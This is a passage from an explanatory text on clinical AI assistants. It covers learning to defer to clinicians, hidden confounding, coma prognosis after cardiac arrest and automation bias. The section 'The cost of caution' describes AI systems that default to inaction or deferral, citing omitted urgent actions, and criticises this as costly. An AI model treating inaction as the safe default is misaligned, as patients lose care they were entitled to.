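Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral, as if whoever receives the cases were equally good at all of them. In the table, the clinician gets 8 of the 20 hardest cases wrong, and the assistant would have got 7 wrong. Deferring those 20 cases leaves the pair with 13 errors, one more than the assistant makes alone. The pair would make the fewest errors, 10, if the assistant kept the hardest cases and deferred the middle 30, where the clinician makes one error and the assistant would make three.

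In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call a method that finds such a division "learning to defer". In their hypothetical example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it, when the model should answer even though it is uncertain. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should also defer less often for that group. Madras and colleagues prove that their method reduces to the older kind of abstention when the doctor's expected loss is the same on every case.

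Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule is for the model to defer when the clinician's chance of being right about cases with the same recorded facts is at least as high as the model's confidence in its top answer. They train the model to answer and to defer jointly, so that a model with limited capacity can use it mainly on the cases that clinicians find hard.

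Later versions of learning to defer add practical detail. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a version with several experts, each with a consultation fee, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system choose what extra information the expert receives. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes that learning to defer treats the human as a fixed decision maker who does not learn, a common simplification in this literature.

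### No answer key for treatment

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag need the recorded facts, the clinician's answer and the correct answer for each past case. A biopsy can supply the correct answer for a diagnosis, but no record shows which treatment would have been better for a patient. Without that answer, nobody can fill in either error column in the table.

Neither of the two obvious substitutes works. The first counts whatever the clinician did as correct. This makes the clinician right every time by definition, so the system learns to hand every case to the clinician.

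The second is to count a treatment as correct if the patient did well. Among the severe surgical cases in the earlier example, 70% survive with surgery and 60% survive without it. This method would count surgery as correct for all of the 70%. But many of them would have lived without it, and surgery may have saved as few as 10% of all the severe patients.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids labelling individual patients. It scores an abstention as the average of the two treatments' outcomes, which is what a coin toss between them would give, plus a fixed bonus. For the severe cases, a coin toss would give 65% survival. With a bonus of 3 points, abstaining scores 68%, which is lower than surgery, so the system recommends surgery. With a bonus of 6 points, abstaining scores 71%, which is higher than surgery, so the system abstains. Somebody has to set the bonus by guessing how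 much better the clinician would do than a coin toss.

### An interval for the benefit

A more direct repair uses the sensitivity analysis described earlier, in which Γ limits how strongly unrecorded facts may have influenced treatment. It has four steps:

1. From the records, estimate how patients with the same recorded facts fare under each treatment.
2. Choose a value of Γ and widen each estimate into a range.
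3. Subtract one range from the other to get an interval for the benefit. Its lower end is the worst case with treatment minus the best case without it, and its upper end is the reverse.
4. Recommend the treatment if the whole interval is above zero, and advise against it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, defer.

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) tested this rule with intervals that also widen when the records contain few similar patients. The error rate among the system's remaining recommendations fell as it deferred more cases. *B-Learner* (2023) repeated the experiment but computed the intervals differently. In both papers, the researchers could count errors only because they had simulated both outcomes for every patient.

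Whether the rule prevents harm in the surgical records depends on Γ. When the records omit severity and Γ is 2, the whole interval is on the side of harm, so the assistant advises against every operation. If surgeons followed that advice, 22.5% of patients would die. When Γ is 4, the assistant knows no more about the effect of surgery, but the interval includes zero, so it defers every case. The surgeons, who can see how severe each case is, then decide as they did before, and 19% of patients die.

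The rule still doesn't account for how good the clinician is. In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) try to include this again by adapting Mozannar and Sontag's training method. They replace the missing correct answers with a penalty for each option, calculated from the ranges.

Suppose that a type of patient has a 55% to 75% chance of survival with surgery and 40% to 60% without it. The benefit of surgery lies between −5 and +35 points, so the interval rule defers. Ghoummaid and Shalit assign each recommendation a loss equal to the most survival it could forgo. This is 60 − 55 = 5 for surgery and 75 − 40 = 35 for no surgery. The loss for deferring depends on what happened when the clinician decided. In their more cautious version, it is the bottom of the survival range for the other treatment minus the patient's actual outcome. If survival scores 100 and death 0, the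 loss for a patient who had surgery and lived is 40 − 100 = −60. This is the lowest of the three losses, so training pushes the system towards deferring such cases.

If a patient had surgery and died, the cost of deferral is 40, and the option with the lowest cost is to recommend surgery, the treatment after which this patient died. Over many patients, these chance effects average out. If 65% of those who had surgery survived, the average cost of deferring them is −25, and deferral still has the lowest cost. With few patients, they may not average out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for this sensitivity to chance in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*. They base the probability of deferral on how far the two ranges overlap. In the example, the ranges overlap only from 55 to 60, so deferral gets less weight than it would if they coincided.

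Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that their method's choice is at least as good for a patient as the clinician's or the interval rule's, provided that both of the patient's potential outcomes fall within their ranges. A patient who lives scores 100 and one who dies scores 0, so neither outcome falls within a range of 55 to 75. The guarantee is therefore more useful for outcomes measured on a continuous scale than for survival.

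Their main experiment used data from a programme of home visits and child care for premature babies. The researchers kept the real facts about the families but simulated the outcomes, and they hid one of the facts from the system. They also constructed the expert, who always chose the best treatment if the mother had worked during pregnancy (59% of cases) and otherwise made the choice recorded in the original data. The system performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it was deferring the cases the expert handled best. It also did better than an earlier method that reweights past patients, including when the assumed amount of hidden confounding was wrong.

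This is a favourable test because the data recorded whether the mother had worked, so the system could learn from it when to defer. In a hospital, a clinician's advantage may come from something unrecorded, such as how the patient looked. The system can then learn only that clinicians do well on average with a broad group of patients. Li and colleagues also tested their method only on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

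### Does the clinician see more?

When there is hidden confounding, deferring to the clinician makes sense if the clinician knows what the record omits. Ghoummaid and Shalit argue that the people who chose past treatments must have had access to the hidden confounder, because by definition it influenced their choices. The study by Schubert and colleagues fits this argument, since doctors who sent heart patients with unremarkable ECGs for catheterisation often turned out to have good reason.

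But a factor can influence treatment without anyone knowing about it. In the example Namkoong and colleagues describe, undiagnosed heart failure delays antibiotics because the doctors have not recognised what is wrong. The heart failure distorts the records as a known factor would, and deferring to the clinician does not reveal it.

Clinicians can also see a fact and draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the surgeons in the example thought severe cases too frail for an operation, and operated on 20% of them and 80% of the mild cases. Severity would influence their choices as strongly as before, but in the wrong direction, and 23.5% of their patients would die, compared with 20% if they operated on everyone and 22.5% if they operated on no one. With Γ at 4, the interval for these surgeons' records also includes zero, so the assistant would defer to them too. Confounding in the records is evidence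 that clinicians were responding to something, but not that their response helped. Madras and colleagues also warn that people can be less accurate than a model despite having extra information.

The clinician who receives the case may not be the one whose decisions are in the records. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method cannot accommodate a different expert. If experienced surgeons made the past decisions and the assistant now defers to a trainee, it has no data on the trainee's results. The method also assumes that clinicians treat deferred patients as they would have without the system, but knowing that the assistant has declined to advise may change what they do.

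A hospital can investigate some of this before it installs the assistant. Gutman and colleagues advise developers to fix the exact moment of the decision and study the staff's routines to work out what the decision maker knew at that point. There is little reason to expect the clinician to do better if that was only a scan and a set of laboratory results that the assistant also has, but more reason if it included an examination of the leg. A stronger test would randomly assign the kind of patients that the assistant defers either to the clinician's own choice or to a fixed treatment. This would show whether clinicians' choices are better on average than the fixed treatment, though it would be ethical only where both arms were acceptable care.

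### The value of waiting

The discussion so far has covered only who should choose between two treatments. When one of them is irreversible, it may be better to delay the choice.

Take a patient with a badly injured leg, and score the possible results from 0 to 100. Amputating now is worth 70. If the doctors wait, there is a 30% chance that the leg recovers, which is worth 100. If it does not, they amputate late, when the patient is sicker, and the result is worth 60. Waiting is therefore worth

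0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72

Waiting scores two points higher than amputating now, even though there is a 70% chance that the leg will have to be amputated. An assistant that recommended whatever seemed most likely to be needed would recommend amputating now.

Waiting is better only because of what the doctors learn. If they waited but then amputated regardless, the result would be worth 60, which is 10 points less than amputating immediately. Seeing which legs recover spares 30% of patients a late amputation, a gain of 40 points each, or 12 on average, so waiting comes out 2 points ahead.

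Suppose that delay does more damage and a late amputation is worth only 50. Delay then loses 20 points and the information gains back 0.3 × 50 = 15, so waiting is worth 65, compared with 70 for amputating now, and the doctors should amputate now. The chance of recovery is the same in both versions, so doctors cannot decide whether to operate from a risk score that estimates only that chance, however accurate it is. They also need an estimate of how fast the patient will get worse. Waiting is better if the chance of recovery is above 25% when a late amputation is worth 60, or above 40% when it is worth 50.

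The calculation assumes that doctors can tell a recovering leg from a failing one after waiting. Suppose they recognise only half of the recovering legs and amputate the others. Waiting is then worth 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 60 = 66, and amputating now is better even in the first version. Waiting would be justified only if they recognised at least five in six recovering legs. An assistant that suggests waiting should therefore also say what sign to look for and when.

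Waiting can also reveal whether the leg would have recovered. When a hospital waits, it collects the outcomes it needs to check its risk score for those patients, but this is no reason to delay when delay would harm the patient.

The timing of a handover also matters. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) describes a system that manages treatment over many steps and can call in a clinician at any of them. At each step, it compares handing over now with continuing for one more step. It hands over if the probability that continuing would leave the patient worse off exceeds a set threshold, after allowing for the demand on the clinician's time. The system can therefore call for help before anything has gone wrong, while the clinician still has options.

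### Rules based on regret

The estimated 30% chance of recovery may be unreliable, for the same reasons that records are hard to interpret. Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, don't use this probability. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

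| | Leg would recover | Leg would fail | Average at 30% recovery | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputate now | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Wait, late amputation worth 60 | 100 | 60 | 72 | 60 | 10 |
| Wait, late amputation worth 50 | 100 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 20 |

If the leg would have recovered, amputating now gives up 30 points. If it would have failed, waiting gives up 10 or 20, depending on the version. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting in both versions, while the average result favours waiting only in the first. Considering only the worst result favours amputating in both.

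The disagreement over the second version shows the main weakness of minimax regret, which is that it ignores probabilities. The rule would still favour waiting if the leg had a 1% chance of recovery, and nearly every patient would then get the worse amputation. It is reasonable only when nobody can say anything useful about the probability. If doctors can at least put the chance of recovery below 40%, operating is better on average in the second version.

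*How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* (Sengupta and Panda, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Regret is the difference in value between two results, so the size of that difference must mean something. Many patients can rank the results (keeping the leg, then an early amputation, then a late one) but cannot say that the first gap is three times the second. A patient who expects to manage well with an artificial leg might rate early amputation at 90 instead of 70, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes both the average and minimax regret favour amputating at once.

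Sengupta and Panda therefore use regret only to break ties. Their proposed system first removes every option that is unsafe or impossible for the patient, then every option that is clearly worse than another. It treats options as equal if they differ by less than a clinically meaningful amount. If several options remain, it can look for more information, ask the patient what matters most, or present the whole list. It can also use minimax regret to choose among them if doctors can measure the outcomes on a sound scale.

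Their example is a patient with severe psoriasis, little money and a history of alcoholism. The system rules out biologic drugs because the patient cannot afford them, and methotrexate because of the danger to the liver. The patient's preferences can then decide among the three remaining drugs. A system that added up points for each drug might have recommended a biologic, since high scores for effectiveness and safety could outweigh the patient's inability to afford it. Sengupta and Panda propose several ways to test their design but report no results. They also warn that the design can become too conservative if developers allow for too much uncertainty.

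### The cost of caution

An assistant that avoids recommending action can look safe because the harm it does is hard to trace. If it recommends an operation and the patient dies, people can blame the recommendation. If the patient dies after it suggests waiting, or after it defers to a clinician who makes the wrong choice, the death looks like the result of the disease.

In the surgical example, always deferring leads to 15 avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients if the assistant could have learned to recommend surgery only for severe cases. Advising against every operation leads to 50. Deferring is much better here, but it is still a mistake, and a hospital would not notice anything unusual about those 15 deaths in its records.

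Failing to act is already a common fault of clinical AI. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), physicians reviewed the decisions that AI systems made during hospital stays. The most common failure they identified was leaving out an urgent action (42.0%), compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. Even among stays that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that the physicians judged could have caused moderate or severe harm. These judgements do not show how many patients would have been hurt, but they count against treating inaction as the safe default.

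*Beyond P-Values* (2026) suggests adding up losses such as late treatment, avoidable complications and missed prevention over time as regret, which compares each action with the best one in hindsight. For a single irreversible decision, we can't know, even in hindsight, which action would have been best, so the total has to come from a model or from average results in a trial.

Workload can also distort how cautious an assistant is. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that, since nobody knows the true amount of hidden confounding, a hospital might choose an assumed amount that produces a deferral rate its staff can handle. This is practical, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on staffing. In the surgical example, a hospital too busy to take back every case might lower Γ from 4 to 2. The assistant would then advise against all surgery, although nothing about the patients or the records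 had changed. It would be more honest to base Γ on the judgment of people who know the surgeons, and to let the assistant abstain when there is no time to hand a case over properly.

When a decision cannot wait long, the clinician needs more than "no recommendation". For the injured leg, the assistant could leave the choice to the surgeon and add that waiting is better if the chance of recovery is above 25%, or above 40% if a late amputation is valued at only 50. The surgeon, who can feel whether the foot is warm, can then judge whether the patient's chance is above the threshold and how soon to check again.

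## What happens to patients when a poor prognosis ends treatment

Doctors who withdraw life support stop treatments that keep a patient alive, such as mechanical ventilation, usually because they judge recovery unlikely. They then do not find out whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing such treatment.

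The clearest case is coma after cardiac arrest, when the heart stops and the brain goes without oxygen. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) reports that more than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation. Many are in a coma at first, and around 70% die in hospital. When doctors believe a patient has no chance of waking, most families choose to end life support.

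Doctors base this forecast on prognostic markers, which are signs of severe brain damage. Four are common:

- The pupils do not react to light, and the eyes do not blink when something touches them.
- The electroencephalogram (EEG), a tracing of the brain's electrical activity, is nearly flat or shows short bursts separated by silence.
- The brain's surface does not respond when doctors stimulate a nerve in the arm. This test is called a somatosensory evoked potential (SSEP).
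- The blood contains a lot of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

Doctors also look at brain scans. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the European guidelines, which tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the arrest before making a prognosis. Two or more unfavourable markers then mean a poor outcome is likely. With one or none, the prognosis is indeterminate, and doctors should keep observing the patient and test again.

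### A forecast that always looks right

Suppose an AI clinical assistant predicts that 100 comatose patients will die, but 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. Continuing treatment would reveal those 20 errors. If doctors instead withdraw life support from all 100, they all die and the forecast appears 100% accurate, as it would if the assistant had picked the patients at random.

A prediction is a self-fulfilling prophecy when it prompts an action that brings about the predicted outcome. Such a prediction may still have been correct, as it was for 80 of these patients. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma whose doctors expect him to have, at best, an extremely poor quality of life. The doctors and his family decide to let him die. The paper considers this a potentially very reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was mistaken,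 nobody can learn from the mistake.

The problem also arises when a model affects the treatment of only some patients. In the next example, a hospital used to continue life support for everyone, and a model learned from its records that 60% of patients without a certain marker recover, compared with 20% of those with it. Doctors then start withdrawing life support from patients with the marker.

| | Patients | Model's forecast of recovery | Recovered before | Recovered after |
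|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Marker | 100 | 20% | 20 | 0 |

Before the change, when one patient recovered and another did not, the model gave the one who recovered a better forecast 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, the figure was 86%. It rose because 20 patients who would have recovered despite a poor forecast died instead.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that, under quite ordinary conditions, using a prediction model to decide treatment can harm patients while the model still appears accurate. Their example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them, so it reserves radiotherapy for those the model predicts will live longest, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to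 radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, and the model appears to distinguish them from the others as well as it did before.

A ranking can also improve because the model helped patients. If the hospital had treated nobody before, and used the model to offer an effective therapy to patients with good forecasts, those patients would live longer and the ranking would improve. A successful model can also look worse. When doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. To interpret a change in ranking, a hospital has to know how it treated patients before. The proof covers only a simple case, in which patients differ by one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

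By contrast, the model in the table lost its calibration. Its 20% forecast was accurate before the change, but afterwards none of those patients recovered. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after has therefore had no effect on patients' outcomes.

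Poor calibration after deployment can thus be a sign that the model changed patients' outcomes, but it does not show whether they improved or worsened. A hospital might respond by updating the model to forecast a 0% chance of recovery for patients with the marker. That forecast would match the records for as long as doctors kept withdrawing life support from these patients, and the model's performance would not reveal the 20 lost recoveries.

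### Asking experts what would have happened

Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by asking specialists. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, a study of 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital. 620 patients woke and left hospital alive, and 340 were still unresponsive at discharge or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment.

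The team recruited 38 experts from several countries and showed each uncertain case to three or four of them. The experts could see the brain scans and EEGs and ask questions. Each then estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges between "no chance" and "more likely than not".

| Chance of recovery | All experts below | Experts split | All experts at or above |
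|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 | 686 | 227 |
| 5% | 988 | 373 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,228 | 185 | 18 |

At least one expert saw a 1% chance or better in 913 cases, or 64%. The team chose 1% because clinicians and others in an earlier survey had considered it a meaningful cut-off. But this way of counting favours optimistic estimates, because a case counts even if only one of three or four experts put the chance that high. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the experts put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

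Two other features of the study probably made the experts too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died. They had also learned to judge such cases in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they had seldom seen what happens to patients with a poor prognosis who stay on it. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chance of recovery at 25% or less. But that test was fairly easy, since the experts saw information up to discharge, and it is weak evidence of their accuracy on patients who died early.

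Without the experts' opinions, the records show only that the recovery rate was between 26%, if none of the uncertain patients could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. As with the bounds for surgery, the width of this range equals the share of outcomes that are missing.

Half of the withdrawals of treatment for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took 91 hours or longer to wake. Many doctors therefore ended treatment while a substantial share of the patients who would eventually wake were still unconscious.

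### Following patients whose treatment continued

Another approach is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after an arrest. Doctors did not withdraw life support from any of them for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them (32.7%) had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst. The other 68 had died or were more seriously disabled.

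The researchers recorded the four markers in the first week and again by day 14. The table covers patients with results for at least two different markers.

| Unfavourable markers | Patients, week one | Good outcome | Patients, by day 14 | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 24 | 67 | 32 |
| One | 18 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Two or more | 15 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

In the first week, 5 of the 18 patients with a single unfavourable marker later did well, and four of these five had none by the second week. Most of the false alarms came from the eye reflexes, which were absent in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well. The EEG gave a false alarm in 2 of 19. The SSEP and NSE gave none, but they missed most of the patients who did badly.

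One patient with two unfavourable markers in the first week also had a good outcome, and both markers had cleared by the second week. None of the patients who had two or more at day 14 did well, but there were only 16 of them, so a true recovery rate as high as about 20% would be compatible with the result. Fewer than half of the patients with no unfavourable markers did well, so having none was not especially reassuring.

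A study can mislead if the patients it excludes differ from those it keeps. To check for this, Goetze and colleagues compared the 39 people they had excluded, whose life support ended within four weeks, with the patients who stayed in the study. The groups looked alike at enrolment, but over the next two weeks the excluded patients came to resemble those with poor outcomes, or looked worse. The SSEP response was absent in 48% of the excluded patients, compared with 7% of patients who did badly and none who did well. A statistical model fitted to the main group gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. The other three had reassuring markers but serious illness in other organs or earlier neurological disease.

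This is fairly good evidence that these hospitals were not withdrawing life support from many patients who would have recovered. One weakness is that the comparison also used each patient's best score on a scale of responsiveness over 14 days, and half of the excluded patients with a known date of death had died by day 11, so those patients had less time to improve. Another is that doctors in the main study knew the marker results, which might have influenced how vigorously they treated patients after the first four weeks.

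### Comparing places that do and do not withdraw

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely or never withdraw life support after cardiac arrest. Lagebrant and colleagues used this difference to estimate what would have happened to 497 patients in two international trials if their life support had continued. It had ended more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers matched these patients with Korean and Italian patients who had the same number of unfavourable markers and were similar in age, length of arrest and other recorded facts.

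Of the 497 patients, 303 had two or more unfavourable markers. The team found Korean matches for 133 of them and Italian matches for 69, and none of the matches had a good outcome after six months. Some of these matches survived with severe disability (15% in Korea and 25% in Italy), while all the matched patients whose life support ended died.

When the team included patients with fewer markers, 55 of 298 Korean matches (18%) and 43 of 166 Italian matches (26%) had good outcomes, compared with only one of the patients whose life support had ended. These percentages understate the recovery rate among patients with an uncertain prognosis, because about half of the Korean matches had two or more markers and none of those patients recovered. Of the other 148, 55 recovered (37%).

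This does not show that 37% of the similar patients who lost life support would have recovered. Their doctors may have seen reasons for pessimism that were not in the records, or known that the patient would not have wanted to live with a disability. Care also differed between countries. When the team matched all eligible patients from both kinds of place, including those who never lost life support, good outcomes were equally common (31% to 32%). This is compatible with withdrawal preventing many recoveries, because the expected difference is small. The team estimated that about 88 of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome with continued treatment, which is only 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials. Better emergency care could easily offset a difference of this size.

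Researchers have made similar comparisons for traumatic brain injury, using data from an American study called TRACK-TBI. They estimated each patient's probability of having life support withdrawn from data on 1,392 patients at 18 trauma centres, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). In *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) then matched 80 of the 90 people who had died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar probability but stayed on treatment. Of the 56 comparison patients they could follow for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or at least 8 of the 56 patients, became at least partly independent.

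Among patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, nobody had regained that much independence at six months, but some had at twelve. UPMC (2026), an American hospital group, reports even later recoveries in a study of more than 500 people with severe brain injuries. Over a third of those who were fully dependent at three months could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by two years. A model trained to predict outcomes at discharge, or even at six months, would classify many of these people as having poor outcomes.

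In the cardiac arrest studies, two or more unfavourable markers are a reliable warning if doctors wait long enough, but the studies differ on how many patients lose a chance of recovery. Lagebrant and colleagues' estimate implies that about 18% of the people whose life support ended could have had a good outcome. Elmer and colleagues' experts gave most of their patients less than a 1% chance of recovery, and Goetze and colleagues found hardly any excluded patients who looked likely to recover.

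The studies disagree partly because they examined different patients. Elmer and colleagues included people who died of organ failure within hours. Only 21% of their uncertain patients had a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock, compared with 62% in the trials that Lagebrant and colleagues used. Such rhythms were much more common among those who recovered. Hospitals also differ in whose treatment they end. Nearly 40% of the trial patients who lost life support had fewer than two unfavourable markers, and forecasts are most likely to be wrong for these patients. The experts' pessimism may explain some of the remaining gap and unrecorded differences between the matched patients the rest, but no existing study can separate the two.

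### What AI forecasts of coma learn from

Developers have built many AI tools to forecast recovery from coma, mostly from EEGs. *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma* compared three of them on 871 recordings from five Dutch hospitals, and a neural network did best. A review, *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?*, describes a network that identified 58% of poor outcomes 12 hours after cardiac arrest with no false positives. *NeuroECG* (2026) presents a tool that uses heart tracings, so hospitals can make a forecast without an EEG.

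A record of no false positives is weaker evidence of accuracy if doctors acted on the same signs. When they withdraw life support partly because of a bad EEG, a patient who could have recovered never shows up as a false positive. The measured false positive rate therefore depends on how developers handle data from patients whose life support was withdrawn, and each of the usual methods has a drawback.

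The simplest approach is to label the deaths of patients whose treatment was withdrawn as poor outcomes. The Dutch comparison put death in the same category as severe disability, so a patient who died after withdrawal got the same label as one who died despite full treatment. Shen and colleagues point out that a model trained on such labels largely learns when doctors withdrew treatment in the past.

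*Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* trains a model only on patients who lived. This prevents past decisions to withdraw treatment from affecting the labels, but the model must then make predictions for patients sicker than any in its training data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier treatment decisions influenced. This reduces the effect of misleading labels but does not provide the correct ones.

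Schoeffer and colleagues trained models on data from 2,676 cardiac arrest patients, using ten ways of handling the 1,650 whose life support had ended. Some methods ignored those patients, and others used the opinions of 38 experts. The ten models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%.

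A hospital that checked these models in the usual way would have no reason to prefer one over another, yet its choice could determine whether a family hears that there is no hope. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better statistical methods will not fix this problem. They suggest that developers instead predict something that doctors can observe and would still find useful.

### A reply on day four

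In one hypothetical case, a patient is still in a coma on the fourth day after a cardiac arrest. The pupils do not react and the eyes do not blink when touched. The EEG is abnormal but not in the worst category, the NSE level is 35 micrograms per litre, and nobody has done an SSEP. The doctor asks an AI clinical assistant whether the patient can recover. A trial protocol such as *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* would have ruled out withdrawing treatment for neurological reasons alone during the first 72 hours, but that period is over. The assistant might reply as follows.

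> Three markers have been tested so far. The eye reflexes are absent, which is unfavourable. The EEG and NSE results are not in the unfavourable range. There is no SSEP result.

The reply begins with the facts the forecast is based on so that the doctor can correct them. It mentions the missing SSEP because a reader could otherwise assume the result was normal.

> This does not meet the European criteria for a likely poor outcome, which require at least two unfavourable markers. The prognosis is uncertain.

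In the Korean and Italian comparison, every patient who recovered was one who did not meet these criteria. This suggests that a single bad sign is less conclusive than it can seem.

In a German study in which treatment continued for at least four weeks, 5 of 18 patients with one unfavourable marker in the first week had moderate disability or better a year later. The other 13 died or had more serious disability.

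The assistant gives the counts instead of "a 28% chance of recovery". With only 18 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%, and a single percentage would suggest that someone had measured this patient's chances.

> That study left out patients whose life support ended early, and they had worse test results on average, so this patient's chance of recovery may be lower than the study's figure. Hospital death rates don't show whether it is, because some of the patients who died might have recovered with more treatment.

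From this, the doctor learns which outcomes are missing and the probable direction of the error. Without the last sentence, a doctor who remembers many similar patients dying might take those deaths as proof that the assistant is too hopeful.

> I suggest checking that no sedative is still acting and arranging an SSEP. I also suggest repeating the reflex tests and EEG during the second week, or sooner if the patient's condition changes. Two or more unfavourable markers at that point would make a good recovery very unlikely. If the reflexes return, the outlook is better.

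As with the injured leg, advice to wait has to include what to look for and when. Goetze and colleagues' figures support repeating the reflex tests in particular. Using the first result instead of the latest one available by day 14 raised the false alarm rate among patients who did well from 3% to 18%.

> This is a forecast, not a recommendation to continue or end life support. Continued treatment could lead to recovery, death or survival with severe disability. You and the family will also need to consider what the patient would have wanted and how the other organs are doing.

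Clinical trials already separate assessing a patient's prognosis from recommending whether to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, has an outside physician assess the prognosis but make no recommendation about withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues note that a family may reasonably decide to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, because the patient would not have accepted the likely disability or the weeks of intensive care. The assistant should make sure that the family does not stop because they believe one absent reflex on day four has ruled out recovery.

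## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

A carefully worded forecast protects a patient only if the doctor can still reject it when it is wrong. To study this, researchers choose cases with known answers, give clinicians correct advice on some and deliberately wrong advice on others, and count how many cases the clinicians get right.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases without advice, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers who compared only right advice with wrong advice would find a drop of 35 points, because that figure includes the 15 points that right advice added. Several of the best-known experiments make only this comparison.

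The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician misses something because the software did not flag it.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how the radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

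| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so the harm alone may be smaller. Sánchez also points out that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many patients automation bias harms. It does not necessarily exaggerate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, though, because readers who see errors in 30% of cases have more reason to be on guard than readers who see them in 1%.

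Errors of omission can be just as large. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose study Sánchez also reviews, had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, the whole drop counts as harm. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many errors.

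Some of this also happens with human advice. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

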